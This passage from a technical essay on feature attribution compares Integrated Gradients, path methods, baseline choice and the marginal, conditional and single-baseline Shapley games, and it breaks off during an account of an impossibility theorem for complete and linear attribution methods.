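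The next step was to show that symmetry rules out every single-path method except the one that uses the straight line. Lerma and Lucas use the example f = x₁x₂ with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. Along the curve x₂ = x₁², x₁ exceeds x₂ between the endpoints, and the attributions are 1/3 and 2/3, although the two features are interchangeable in f. If a path leaves the diagonal only briefly, the proof uses a symmetric function that is flat everywhere except on that stretch, so nothing elsewhere can cancel the imbalance.

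### Why symmetry was not enough

The symmetry axiom does not constrain interchangeable features whose values differ in the input or the baseline, so the path between such an input and baseline can take any route. Lerma and Lucas gave a formula for paths that are straight whenever the axiom applies and curved otherwise.

Their formula gives a non-monotone path between some pairs of points, though they intended every path to be monotone. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3), for instance, x₁ first drops below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a version that works for features between 0 and 1. It puts feature i at x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²) at time t. This path method and Integrated Gradients both satisfy symmetry, but they can give different attributions. For f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, ½), the path method gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, while Integrated Gradients gives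 0.25 to each.

Lerma and Lucas called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line. That is fair, but their result means that the straight line needs a justification other than symmetry.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger axiom, under which swapping the values of two interchangeable features must also swap their attributions. This axiom also fails to single out Integrated Gradients, because another path method can satisfy it by using a path with a corner for one particular pair of points and the mirror-image path for the mirrored pair.

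Affine scale invariance, the axiom about changes of units, closes the gap. If attributions must stay the same when a feature is rescaled or shifted, one can rescale and shift every problem so that the baseline is (0, …, 0) and the input is (1, …, 1). The path between any two points is then a stretched copy of a single path between those corners. All the features are equal at both corners, so symmetry forces that single path onto the diagonal. Stretching keeps it straight, so the path between any baseline and input is a straight line.

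### Why the cost-sharing theorem did not carry over

In Friedman's setting, costs never fall when demand rises, no cost share is negative, and the cost function has no kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that models break all three conditions. In the loan model, more debt lowers the probability of approval, so a complete method must sometimes return negative attributions. Allowing these also allows paths along which a feature's value both rises and falls.

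One of their counterexamples uses f = x₁x₂² again. The path goes once around the unit square and then along the diagonal:

1. From (0, 0) to (1, 0), the output stays at 0.
2. From (1, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises by 1, and x₂ gets +1.
3. From (1, 1) to (0, 1), the output falls by 1, and x₁ gets −1.
4. From (0, 1) to (0, 0), the output stays at 0.
5. From (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the diagonal, x₁ gets 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3.

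The total attributions are −2/3 for x₁ and 5/3 for x₂. The method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, as well as affine scale invariance if one stretches the same path to fit other pairs of points. But raising either feature never lowers this model's output, so no monotone path or average of monotone paths could give x₁ a negative attribution.

Each additional lap subtracts another 1 from x₁'s attribution and adds 1 to x₂'s. The four axioms therefore don't limit how large an attribution can be, although they were supposed to leave only sensible methods. It is also unclear exactly which methods satisfy them. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that every such method is an average of path methods whose paths may double back but have bounded length, and left the question open.

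### The repair

The missing condition is non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative attributions such as the −2/3 above. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for smooth models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of one or more monotone path methods.

The proof adds a linear function to a smooth model so that the sum never decreases in any input, as Friedman's theorem requires of cost functions. For example, f = x₁x₂ − 2x₁ decreases in x₁ on the unit square, but adding 2x₁ gives x₁x₂, which never decreases in either input. Friedman's theorem therefore applies to x₁x₂. Completeness and dummy determine the attributions of 2x₁, and by linearity, subtracting them from those of x₁x₂ gives the attributions of f. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max operations if the paths almost never run along a kink.

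The corrected theorem still allows many attributions. For x₁x₂², each one-at-a-time path is monotone, and averaging these paths with different weights gives every split from (0, 1) to (1, 0). For this model, the four axioms require only that the attributions be nonnegative and add up to 1.

Non-decreasing positivity also excludes some methods that people have reasons to use. Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed a path that gradually removes the blur from an image, and a pixel can brighten and then darken along this path. A similar problem arises in attributing to internal neurons, because a neuron's activation may rise and fall as the input moves along a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that paths that double back can be useful.

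### Four ways to single out Integrated Gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four characterizations, each of which adds something to pick out the straight line.

| What singles out the straight line | Full set of axioms | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and units | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Methods that use a single monotone path |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | All methods with a single baseline |
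| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a single baseline, for smooth models |
| Products of powers | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under polynomial approximation | All methods with a single baseline, for smooth models |

**Proportionality** requires that when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. Suppose a loan applicant has two jobs, paying 60 and 90, and the lender's model adds the two incomes and caps the total at 60. Compared with no income, the jobs raise the output by 0.30. Proportionality requires attributions of 0.12 and 0.18, which Integrated Gradients returns. Shapley values give each job 0.15, because either one would reach the cap alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems at first more natural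 for sharing costs than for explaining models. It is hard to see why an applicant should care about proportionality, since losing either job would leave the output unchanged.

**Symmetric monotonicity** concerns the attribution per unit of change, aᵢ / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the slope of f in feature i is nowhere larger than the slope of g in feature j, then feature i must not get more per unit in f than feature j gets in g. A feature that does not change must get zero. Together with completeness and dummy, this axiom determines the split for f = x₁x₂². The slope of f in x₁ is x₂², which is also the slope in x₂ of the one-feature function g = x₂³/3. By completeness and dummy, x₂ gets 1/3 in g, so x₁ must get 1/3 in f, which leaves 2/3 for x₂. Anyone who prefers an equal split must therefore reject the principle that these equal slopes should get equal credit. For networks with ReLU operations, the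 theorem needs either non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom or a version of symmetric monotonicity that compares differences instead of slopes.

The rule for products of powers divides the output in proportion to the exponents. For f = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2), x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101. The continuity condition extends the rule to any model that polynomials approximate well, by requiring the attributions of the polynomials to approach those of the model. Shapley values split the output equally here, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive. But setting either feature to zero would make the output zero, and the equal split is more informative for a user who wants to know about that effect.

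### What a uniqueness theorem proves about usefulness

Anyone who accepts the axioms of a uniqueness theorem has to accept the method, but the theorem gives no reason to accept the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, because researchers in cost sharing have shown that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. They suggest reading the less common axioms as descriptions of the situations in which Integrated Gradients is preferable.

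The theorems also concern only how to divide joint effects. The loan model has none, so every path in the table above would still give income +0.10, even though a raise could not improve the result. Choosing a different path therefore cannot make the attribution answer the counterfactual question. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also agree on any sum of one-feature functions and products of two features. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) compared the two methods on networks for brain imaging data and found no significant difference in their results.

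For f = x₁x₂², Integrated Gradients happens to give useful information about small changes. At (1, 1), raising x₁ by 1% raises the output by about 1%, and raising x₂ by 1% raises it by about 2%, the same ratio as their attributions of 1/3 and 2/3. This works because multiplying both features by c multiplies the output by c³. For any function that scales by a fixed power in this way, unlike the loan model, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by that power.

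Sundararajan and colleagues' applications are better evidence that Integrated Gradients is useful than the uniqueness theorem is. In a chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the architecture, which didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of their neighbours, so the network could not tell these atoms apart. In a network that classifies questions, they found from the attributions that the name "charles" triggered a prediction that the answer was yes or no. A developer can confirm either finding by examining or running the network, and neither depends on Integrated Gradients being unique. The chemistry finding did benefit from symmetry, since a method that changed the atoms in a fixed order could have given interchangeable atoms different attributions.

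### Paths that adapt to the model

Some researchers replace the straight line with another path. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) argue that much of the noise in attribution maps comes from steep regions that the straight line crosses. Their method changes the features with the smallest slopes first, so that the path avoids accumulating large gradients from nearby inputs with very high or very low predictions.

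A path chosen this way depends on the model, which conflicts with linearity. For f = x₁x₂ + x₁, on a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope at the start is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂. So x₂ moves first without changing the output, and x₁ then gets the whole increase of 2. For g = x₁x₂ + x₂, x₂ likewise gets the whole increase. Subtracting x₁ from f leaves x₁x₂, which by linearity should have attributions of (1, 0). Subtracting x₂ from g leaves the same function, which by linearity should have attributions of (0, 1), so no linear method can give both f and g these attributions.

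For someone explaining a single classifier, a cleaner map may matter more than linearity. But the characterizations above no longer apply, because they assume that the path depends only on the baseline and the input. The appendix to *Guided Integrated Gradients* proves that the method preserves symmetry when two interchangeable features stay equal along the whole path, the same condition that Lerma and Lucas found for fixed paths.

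Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also argue that the straight-line path causes flawed attributions. They replace it with a geodesic, the shortest curve between two points when the measure of distance varies from place to place. If that measure depends on the model, their method fails to satisfy linearity for the same reason.

*Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, a forum post about attributing a network's behaviour to its internal activations, argues in the other direction. It adds an axiom of consistency under changes of coordinates and claims that only the straight line satisfies it. If the axes are rotated, changing one coordinate at a time gives a different path, but the straight line stays the same. This is a good reason to prefer the straight line where the choice of axes is arbitrary, as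 it may be for activations. It matters less for a loan application, where there is little reason to replace income and debt with a mixture of the two. The proof sketch also starts from Friedman's theorem, so it needs non-decreasing positivity or something like it.

### Choosing the baseline

All of these theorems take the baseline as given, and the axioms hold for any baseline. The baseline can matter more than the path. With the typical applicant as the baseline, income had the loan applicant's largest positive attribution. With zeros as the baseline, the attributions are +0.30, +0.35 and −0.20, and the credit score has the largest.

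Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions account for the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs. The zero applicant meets this condition, with an output of 0.05, although no real applicant has a credit score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the baseline should also lack any signal, like a black image or one made of random noise. A photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero, but if it were the baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant would include artefacts of the altered microscope.

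For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline that replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. No word has this embedding, but the paper justifies the choice on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, which approach zero as importance decreases.

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives black pixels zero attribution, because any feature that equals its baseline value gets zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird and may rely most on its black pixels. Every monotone path method has this well-known defect.

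One remedy, from a TensorFlow tutorial, is to average the attributions from a black baseline and a white one. For a linear model this gives the same result as a single mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels get zero instead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines other alternatives, including blurred copies of the image, Gaussian noise and uniform noise. Blurring leaves the middle of a uniform area unchanged, so with a blurred baseline a patch of clear sky would get zero whatever its colour. With a noise baseline, the attributions depend on the random draw unless they are averaged over many draws.

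Kindermans and colleagues (2017) proposed a test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that exposes a less obvious dependence on the baseline. They add a constant to every input, adjust the network so that its outputs stay the same, and check whether the attributions change. Suppose the lender starts storing credit scores as points above 300 and raises the constant in its model from 0.05 to 0.20 to keep every applicant's output the same. For a score of 700, now stored as 400, gradient times input falls from +0.35 to +0.20. Integrated Gradients still gives +0.05 if the baseline applicant's score is also converted, from 600 to 300, as affine scale invariance guarantees. But if the developer's code always uses zero as the baseline, the attribution falls from +0.35 to +0.20, because zero now stands for a score of 300. The same thing can happen with photographs, because many pipelines subtract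 the average colour from each image before the network receives it, and a vector of zeros then represents an average colour instead of black.

Zero may also lack a natural meaning. Lelièvre and Chen studied networks that predict properties of a picture from a viewer's brain activity, and noted that activity in a resting brain rarely stays at zero. They drew baselines at random from the dataset and averaged the attributions, using 32 baselines and 32 steps for each. The attributions then add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Erion and colleagues (2021) had argued for using training images as baselines because black and white images lie outside the data. SHAP also compares an input with a distribution of reference inputs.

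*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) takes its baselines from the neighbourhood of the input, which changes what the attributions measure. If the lender compares the applicant with others who earn between 65 and 95, income gets an attribution of zero, correctly indicating that a modest raise would not help. As the baselines move closer to the input, the attribution per unit of change approaches the gradient, which Sensitivity(a) was meant to rule out as an attribution method.

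## Shapley values and the choice of game

The baseline is one part of a larger choice that users of Shapley values must make. These values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that four axioms allow only one way to divide the earnings. SHAP applies his formula to a model's output. To turn the model into a game, users must first decide what its output is when some features are absent, and the theorem doesn't cover that decision.

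### The theorem of 1953

A game has n players and a function v that gives the payoff v(S) of every group S of players, with a payoff of zero for the empty group. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order. The second bracket is what player i adds on joining S, and the first is the probability that exactly the members of S joined earlier. The Shapley value is therefore player i's average contribution over all n! orders.

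With two players there are only two orders, and the formula for player 1 becomes

φ₁ = ½ × v({1}) + ½ × [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

The first term is half of what player 1 earns alone. The second is half of what the full group would lose if player 1 left.

The four axioms are:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full group. This is completeness under its older name.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
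- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's value in the sum is the sum of the player's values in the two games.

The proof that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity builds every game out of simple ones. In a simple game, a fixed team earns an amount c if all its members are present, and nothing otherwise. Players outside the team add nothing, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. The members are interchangeable, so they share c equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every game is a sum of simple games in exactly one way, so additivity determines its values. For example, suppose two players earn 3 and 5 alone and 10 together. This game is the sum of a simple game worth 3 for player 1, one worth 5 for player 2, and one worth 2 for the pair. The players split the 2 equally, so their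 Shapley values are 4 and 6.

This proof relies mostly on additivity, which is the hardest axiom to defend. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", because the sum of two games has no particular meaning for the players. Without additivity, the other axioms would allow a rule that gives zero to the dummies and splits the total equally among everyone else. The loan applicant's output was 0.05 above the baseline's, so this rule would give income, credit score and debt about +0.017 each, although debt lowered the output. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for saying anything meaningful about a model that is itself a sum, but they doubt that it helps with other models.

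### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the theorem to machine learning under the name SHAP. They consider methods that explain f(x) by a sum φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. They count LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP among these methods, and they ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: when every feature is present, the sum equals f(x).
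- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a second model gives feature i at least as large a contribution to every group as the first model does, feature i's attribution in the second model must not be smaller.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among additive feature attribution methods, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

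The theorem is false as stated. It adapts a 1985 result by Young that assumes symmetry, an assumption Lundberg and Lee claimed was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, refuted the claim with a method that changes the features one at a time in a fixed order, which breaks symmetry. Its attributions sum to the total, and it is consistent because a feature that adds at least as much to every group in one model as in another also adds at least as much to the group that precedes it. Van Batenburg (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a further counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored. Few people would object to assuming symmetry, but without it a method can satisfy all three advertised properties and still depend on the order in which the features are listed.

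Lundberg and Lee's second theorem made Shapley values practical to estimate. An exact calculation needs the payoffs of all 2ⁿ groups of n features, which is 8 groups for the loan model but over a billion for a model with 30 features. They showed that the Shapley values are also the coefficients of a weighted linear regression on the groups, much like the one LIME fits. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting this regression to a sample of the groups. The weights are largest for groups that are almost empty or almost full. With 15 features, a group of one or fourteen gets about 1,700 times the weight of a group of seven.

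Deep SHAP applies Shapley values to a neural network one layer at a time, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that this loses the guarantees of Shapley values. Take the function x₁x₂x₃, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0). A network that first multiplies x₁ by x₂ gives them a quarter each and x₃ a half. A network that first multiplies x₂ by x₃ gives them a quarter each and x₁ a half. Both networks compute the same function but receive different attributions, so Deep SHAP violates implementation invariance. It also violates symmetry, because the three variables are interchangeable in the function but get unequal shares.

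### Three ways to leave a feature out

A lender cannot run its model on an applicant who has a debt and a credit score but no income. Something has to stand in for the income, and the rule for choosing it defines the game. Three rules are common:

| Game | What replaces the absent features | Payoff of group S |
|---|---|---|
| Single-baseline | Their values in one baseline input x′ | Output with S taken from x and the rest from x′, minus f(x′) |
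| Marginal | Values from inputs drawn at random from the data | Average output with S taken from x and the rest from the random inputs, minus the average output |
| Conditional | Values from inputs in the data that agree with x on S | Average output over those inputs, minus the average output |

Some papers call the marginal game "interventional" and the conditional game "observational". The two games are the same if the features are independent, because knowing the values of some features doesn't change the distribution of the others.

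Consider a model that ignores one of its features, f = x₁, on data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the values 0 and 1 are equally likely. This is an example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. At the input (1, 1) the average outputs are:

| Features present | Marginal game | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
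| x₂ only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal game, x₁ adds ½ in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are (½, 0). In the conditional game, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too, so whichever feature comes first adds ½ and the other adds nothing. The attributions are then (¼, ¼), and x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

This looks like a violation of the dummy axiom, but Shapley's axiom concerns the players of the game. In the conditional game x₂ is not a dummy player, since adding it to the empty group raises the payoff. As Janzing and colleagues put it, the axioms hold for the game, while the user cares whether they hold for f. (*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports non-zero values for features that are irrelevant to a prediction in a different, logical sense.)

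The game matters even when the model uses every feature. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a moving company whose model recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and the remaining 10% are women who do not. For a man who lifts well, four published formulations give these attributions:

| How the absent features are filled in | Being male | Lifting well |
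|---|---|---|
| Conditional game | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal game | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each absent feature drawn separately from its own distribution | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All possible values equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model requires both properties and treats them alike, but in the marginal game lifting gets nine times as much credit as being male, because a randomly chosen applicant is probably already male. Merrick and Taly regard this as an artefact of the data. Janzing and colleagues defend a similar asymmetry in the model x₁ + x₂, arguing that a value further from its average contributes more to the output's distance from its average. Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. A job applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know what the model requires, and the 0.050 credited to being male is a poor guide to that.

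### The case for the marginal game

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional game. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they computed marginal ones instead and justified the substitution by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal game. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the applicant's real income, debt and savings. To find out what an input does, one sets it to a value and leaves the others alone. Setting x₁ by hand does not change x₂, even if the two always move together in the population, so the absent features should keep their ordinary distribution, as they do in the marginal game. The marginal game also always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores.

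Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements, and found much smaller errors for the marginal game. These results add nothing to the argument, because they took the correct attribution to be the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which is what the marginal game gives for a linear model.

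The marginal game is also easy to interpret because, as Merrick and Taly prove, its Shapley values are the averages of the single-baseline values over all the baselines in the data. A user can therefore look at the separate comparisons before averaging them. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, because positive and negative values cancelled out. It still had the largest absolute attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Sampling error can also make the average misleading. With 100 baselines, its 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15.

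The average depends on the baselines, so Merrick and Taly want users to choose baselines that fit their question. In one example, a model that predicts whether a borrower will default gives an application a score of 0.28, and the application is rejected. When the baselines are all applications, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each get an attribution of 0.00. When the baselines are only the accepted applications, the attributions are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison fits an applicant's question about why others got a loan and he did not.

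### The case for the conditional game

The main objection to the marginal game is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. In the example with f = x₁, it evaluates the model at (1, 0), although x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which a third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third feature with a random value almost certainly breaks that relation, and the model has learned little about such inputs. They also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

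The objection is strongest when two models agree on every real case. On the data above, f = x₁ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 always give the same output, and training on the same data could produce either. The marginal game gives (½, 0) for f and (¼, ¼) for g, while the conditional game gives (¼, ¼) for both. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues more generally that the single-baseline and marginal games overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of its statistics. The distinction between f and g may not matter to a company that will only use the model on real applicants, but it is essential to an engineer who wants to know which sensor the model reads in case one breaks.

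The conditional game can also reveal proxies, which Kumar and colleagues give as a second reason to want it. A lender may remove race from its model and keep the postcode. The marginal game correctly gives race zero, since the model doesn't use it. The conditional game can give race credit because race helps to predict the postcode. But an auditor cannot tell from the number alone whether the model uses a feature directly or through a proxy. In the hiring example, if the company recommends every man and no woman, the conditional game gives 0.05 each to being male and lifting well, as though the model relied on both.

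The conditional game is also hard to estimate, because it requires the distribution of the absent features given every possible group of present ones, and the data rarely suffice for all of these. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that using only the inputs that match exactly can make all the attributions equal, whatever the model is. If no one else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, debt or credit score, each of these alone singles out the applicant, so whichever feature comes first explains the entire difference. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of its ten features. Under the conditional game, the seven unused features also received attributions, and after Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten attributions were identical. Treating nearby values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions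 then depend on what counts as nearby.

Adding copies of a feature also changes its attribution. In the conditional game for f = x₁, x₁ gets ½ if it is the only player, ¼ if its copy x₂ is also a player, and 1/6 if there is a third identical feature. As Kumar and colleagues note, two auditors who disagree about which features to include can report different attributions for what is in effect the same model. They discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders that place causes before their effects. Under this proposal, x₁ gets the full ½ if it is known to cause x₂, but x₂ gets it if x₂ causes x₁, even though the model doesn't use x₂. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

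A conditional attribution can also have the wrong sign for someone who wants to know how changing a feature would change the output. Sundararajan and Najmi use f = 100x + y, with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attribution to y is about +16 at (1, 0) but about −8 at (1, 1), even though both y and the output are higher at (1, 1). Observing y = 0 raises the expected output only because it implies that x = 1.

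The conditional game satisfies linearity if the players stay the same across models. Sundararajan and Najmi say that it violates linearity, but their example changes the players. It treats one model as a function of x alone and another as a function of y alone, then compares them with their sum, in which both features are players. Whenever features are dependent, the conditional game does lack a different property, which Bilodeau and colleagues call "linear", because y's attribution in a sum of one-feature functions can depend on the function of x.

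### The case for a single baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the single-baseline game, which they call Baseline Shapley, partly because they can prove a uniqueness theorem about f itself. They show that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the usual axioms, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls when feature i rises, then raising feature i must not lower its attribution. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only method is again Integrated Gradients.

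They also see the baseline as a way to fit an explanation to its reader. For example, a rejected applicant cannot become younger, so the baseline can use the applicant's own age. Age then gets zero attribution, and the attributions cover only what the applicant could change. The same rule hides a blackbird's black pixels when the baseline is black, but here it is useful. They admit that sometimes no baseline is compelling, and suggest averaging over several, which leads back to the marginal game.

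### Where the dispute stands

Papers published since 2025 do not agree on which game to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional game as the standard in the field, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal game. Two reports of "SHAP values" may therefore address different questions.

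Much of the new work tries to make the conditional game usable. *shapr* (2025) presents R and Python software that estimates the conditional values, and warns that the marginal ones are misleading when features are highly dependent. *Semiparametric Inference* notes that neither this package nor the newer xplainfi provides confidence intervals with proven coverage for its conditional importances, and tries to provide them for importance scores that summarise a whole dataset.

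Other work has sought principles for choosing a game. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes theoretical criteria for this choice as a recent development. It favours replacing conditional averages with another kind of projection, called oblique, which explicitly accounts for the dependence between features. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) takes the more permissive view that different games suit different questions, and includes games that divide up the uncertainty of a prediction instead of the prediction itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice of game is often the most consequential one in a Shapley analysis. It recommends the marginal game for debugging and causal questions, and the conditional game for measuring a feature's predictive importance in the observed data.

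That division of labour is a sensible rule for choosing between the two, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the marginal game inaccurately. It presents the game as showing how the prediction would change "if I forced feature i to take its baseline value", which is not true for most models.

### Questions that no game answers

The models f = x₁x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Shapley values for the single-baseline game are (½, ½) for both models, and so are the Integrated Gradients attributions. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output of f by 1 and the output of g by ½. The Shapley values are also (½, ½) for h = max(x₁, x₂), where setting x₁ to 0 doesn't change the output.

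| Model | Attributions | Output gained by adding x₁ to the baseline | Output lost by removing x₁ from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (½, ½) | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | ½ | ½ |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (½, ½) | 1 | 0 |

The pattern arises because the two-player formula computes an attribution by averaging the last two columns. A user who wants to know what forcing x₁ to its baseline value would do needs the last column alone, which equals the attribution only in the additive model. Kumar and colleagues also note that, for any number of features, the effect of changing one input to its baseline value is just one of the contributions that the formula averages. Another game would give the three models different attributions, but the user would still receive an average of several effects and could not extract the one they need.

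Kumar and colleagues show that for a product of independent features with means of zero, every feature gets the same attribution, regardless of its value. At (10, 0.1), the output of x₁x₂ is 1 and each feature gets ½, although raising x₂ by 0.1 would double the output and raising x₁ by 0.1 would add only 0.01.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients may also disagree when features interact. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Shapley values give (½, ½) and Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), and Sundararajan and colleagues left the choice between them to taste. The equal split suits the change of setting either feature to 0, which lowers the output to 0. Integrated Gradients suits small changes, since a small increase in x₁ raises the output and a small change in x₂ does nothing. Both methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetry and affine scale invariance, so these axioms cannot decide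 between them.

Demand monotonicity does favour Shapley values here. If x₁ rises from 1 to 4, the output rises from 1 to 3, but x₁'s attribution under Integrated Gradients falls from 1 to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller feature. Proportionality favours Integrated Gradients on other functions. Each axiom picks out its own method, so someone who has no view about the methods is unlikely to have a firm one about the axioms. (Sundararajan and Najmi return to the example at (5, 1) and report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. Their own definition gives ½ and ½, since the minimum is zero unless both features are present.)

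Shapley values can be misleading about how to change a feature even when no features interact. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a single feature, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, against an average of 0. The marginal and conditional games are identical here, and efficiency alone fixes the attribution at +2. Since 2 is the model's highest output, moving x in either direction would lower it, even though the above-average x and its large positive attribution might lead someone to try raising it further.

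## The theorem that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing

In that last model, Shapley values give x an attribution of +2 at a point where raising x lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if a method is complete and linear, no way of reading its attributions is reliable across a moderately rich class of models, even if the reader allows for the attribution's size, the baseline and the attributions of the other features. Their paper appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. "Linear" has its weaker meaning here, which concerns only models that are sums of one-feature functions. Integrated Gradients and the marginal form of SHAP have both properties.

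### The user as a tester of hypotheses

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user of an attribution as carrying out a statistical test. The user wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by at most δ from its value in the input x. The null hypothesis might be that the output falls as the feature rises, and the alternative that it rises. The user cannot run the model and sees only the attributions at x.

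A test h maps that list to the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis in favour of the alternative. For a fixed rule such as "reject whenever the attribution is negative", this probability is always 0 or 1. Values in between allow for users who decide at random in doubtful cases.

Let F₀ be the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true, F₁ the set for which the alternative is true, and a(f) the list of attributions for model f at x. The two measures of quality are

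true negative rate = inf over f in F₀ of [1 − h(a(f))]

true positive rate = inf over f in F₁ of h(a(f))

The infimum, inf, is the greatest lower bound, so each rate describes the model on which the test does worst. If the true positive rate is 0.9, the test rejects a false null hypothesis with probability at least 0.9, whichever model in F₁ the user happens to face. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and its worst-case probability is one minus the true negative rate. Failing to reject a false one is a type II error, with worst-case probability one minus the true positive rate. (The paper's text swaps these two names.)

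A perfect test has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 1. In the theorem, "random guessing" means ignoring the attributions and rejecting with probability q. This gives a true positive rate of q and a true negative rate of 1 − q, which add up to 1 for any q. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a complete and linear method, the two rates of any test add up to at most 1.

### Two models that share an attribution

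An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be x = 0 and the baseline be 2, and suppose the user asks about the range from −1 to 1. Within that range, the first model is f(x) = x, which rises, and the second is f(x) = −x, which falls. Outside the range, either model may do anything, and the user's question doesn't concern its behavior there.

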